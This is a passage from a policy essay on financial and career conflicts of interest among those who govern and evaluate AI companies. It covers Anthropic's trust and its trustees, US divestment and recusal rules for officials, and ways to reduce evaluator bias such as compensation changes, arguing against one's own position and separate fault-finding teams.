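Fried, who commented before the listing changed the rules, thinks such a trust is workable because its trustees can be dismissed. Trustees who know they can lose their positions will push the company a little but back off before a fight. That reassures investors, but for the public it means the trust is likely to be weakest in the case it exists for, a dispute over a delay that would cost shareholders a great deal of money.

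Trustees may also have interests other than shares. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company to get the job. But a trustee who might like to work there could hurt their chances by annoying its founders. A rule barring trustees from joining the company for a few years after they leave the trust would be simple to write.

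The trust has also moved away from technical expertise. Its first members included Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers. The four trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, an astrophysicist, and Ben Bernanke, who had reassured Congress about subprime mortgages in 2007. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. These trustees may be less biased about alignment than someone who has built a career on it, but they will have to rely on Anthropic's staff to explain the evidence.

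The trust's influence should grow if the founders leave. Lichtenberg reports that their special share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust has not publicly opposed the founders on anything important, and until it does or the share disappears, nobody will know how strong it is. Fried and Reiter add that restraint at one or two companies would achieve little, because competitors would rush to take the business they gave up.

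### Rules for officials

American law is stricter about officials' shares than any AI company is about evaluators' shares. Executive branch officials commit a crime if they take a substantial part in a particular matter that affects their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child or a company they are negotiating to join. They can avoid this by selling the investment (divestment) or leaving the decision to someone else (recusal). The rules exempt diversified funds and small holdings, such as up to $15,000 of shares in a listed company that is a party to the matter.

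The law also lets officials who have to divest postpone the capital gains tax by moving the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Henry Paulson used this rule when he left Goldman Sachs to run the Treasury in 2006 and sold nearly $500 million of its shares. An AI engineer with $20 million in stock could do the same if she joined a government testing institute, but at a non-profit evaluator she would have to pay the tax when she sold. Extending the relief to non-profit evaluators might be a cheap way to recruit people with the right knowledge.

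These rules have large gaps. They don't bind the president, the vice-president or members of Congress. They cover decisions about particular companies or a fairly narrow industry, so they would probably apply to approving one AI model but probably not to a broad plan for the economy. The government can also waive them, as it did for David Sacks. And they don't address an official's interest in economic growth before an election, because that interest isn't an asset the official can sell.

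Selling shares doesn't remove loyalty either. During the 2008 crisis, critics accused Paulson of favouring his old colleagues at Goldman, two years after he had sold his stake. No study seems to have measured whether officials' opinions change after they divest. The experiments on roles give some reason to doubt that they do, since people stayed biased after they had stopped arguing for a side.

### What the remedies cost

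Every rule that excludes people with a stake in AI also excludes some of the best-informed people. If only people who had never worked for an AI company could evaluate its models, few evaluators would understand how those models are trained. Recusal has the same drawback, because the official who knows most about chips may be the one who has to step aside. A company or regulator can reduce this loss of expertise by letting experts with a stake give evidence while someone else makes the decision. That was roughly the idea behind the trust, and it depends on the experts telling the trustees what they need to know.

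Pay rules can also drive researchers away from safety work. Carlsmith worried that if safety staff had to give up equity without getting its full value in cash, strong researchers who care about both safety and money would choose capabilities work instead. Full compensation is expensive when share prices are rising fast. A cash salary set in January 2026 to match a colleague's equity would have looked like a very bad deal by December, even if it was fair when it was set. Companies would have to adjust evaluators' pay afterwards without linking it to the share price, because that link would give evaluators the same incentive as equity.

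Having people argue against their own position can reduce bias without changing their incentives, and it costs almost nothing. The students in Babcock's experiment who wrote down the weaknesses in their own case were far less biased, although their grades still depended on winning. An AI company could require everyone who approves a model to write the best case against releasing it before they see anyone else's opinion. It could also give a separate team the job of finding faults, as NASA did with the shuttle's software. Either measure could become a formality, especially if managers never act on the answers.

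These measures don't change who applied for the job. If a company has hired mostly people who think catastrophe is unlikely, they will still think so even if it replaces their shares with cash. Assigning evaluators at random has the same limit, because the people who train as AI safety evaluators are mostly those who were already worried about AI. A regulator could pair evaluators who began with opposite views and ask them to agree in advance on which test results would change their minds. Neither would become impartial, but a conclusion they both accepted would be hard to attribute to their initial opinions.
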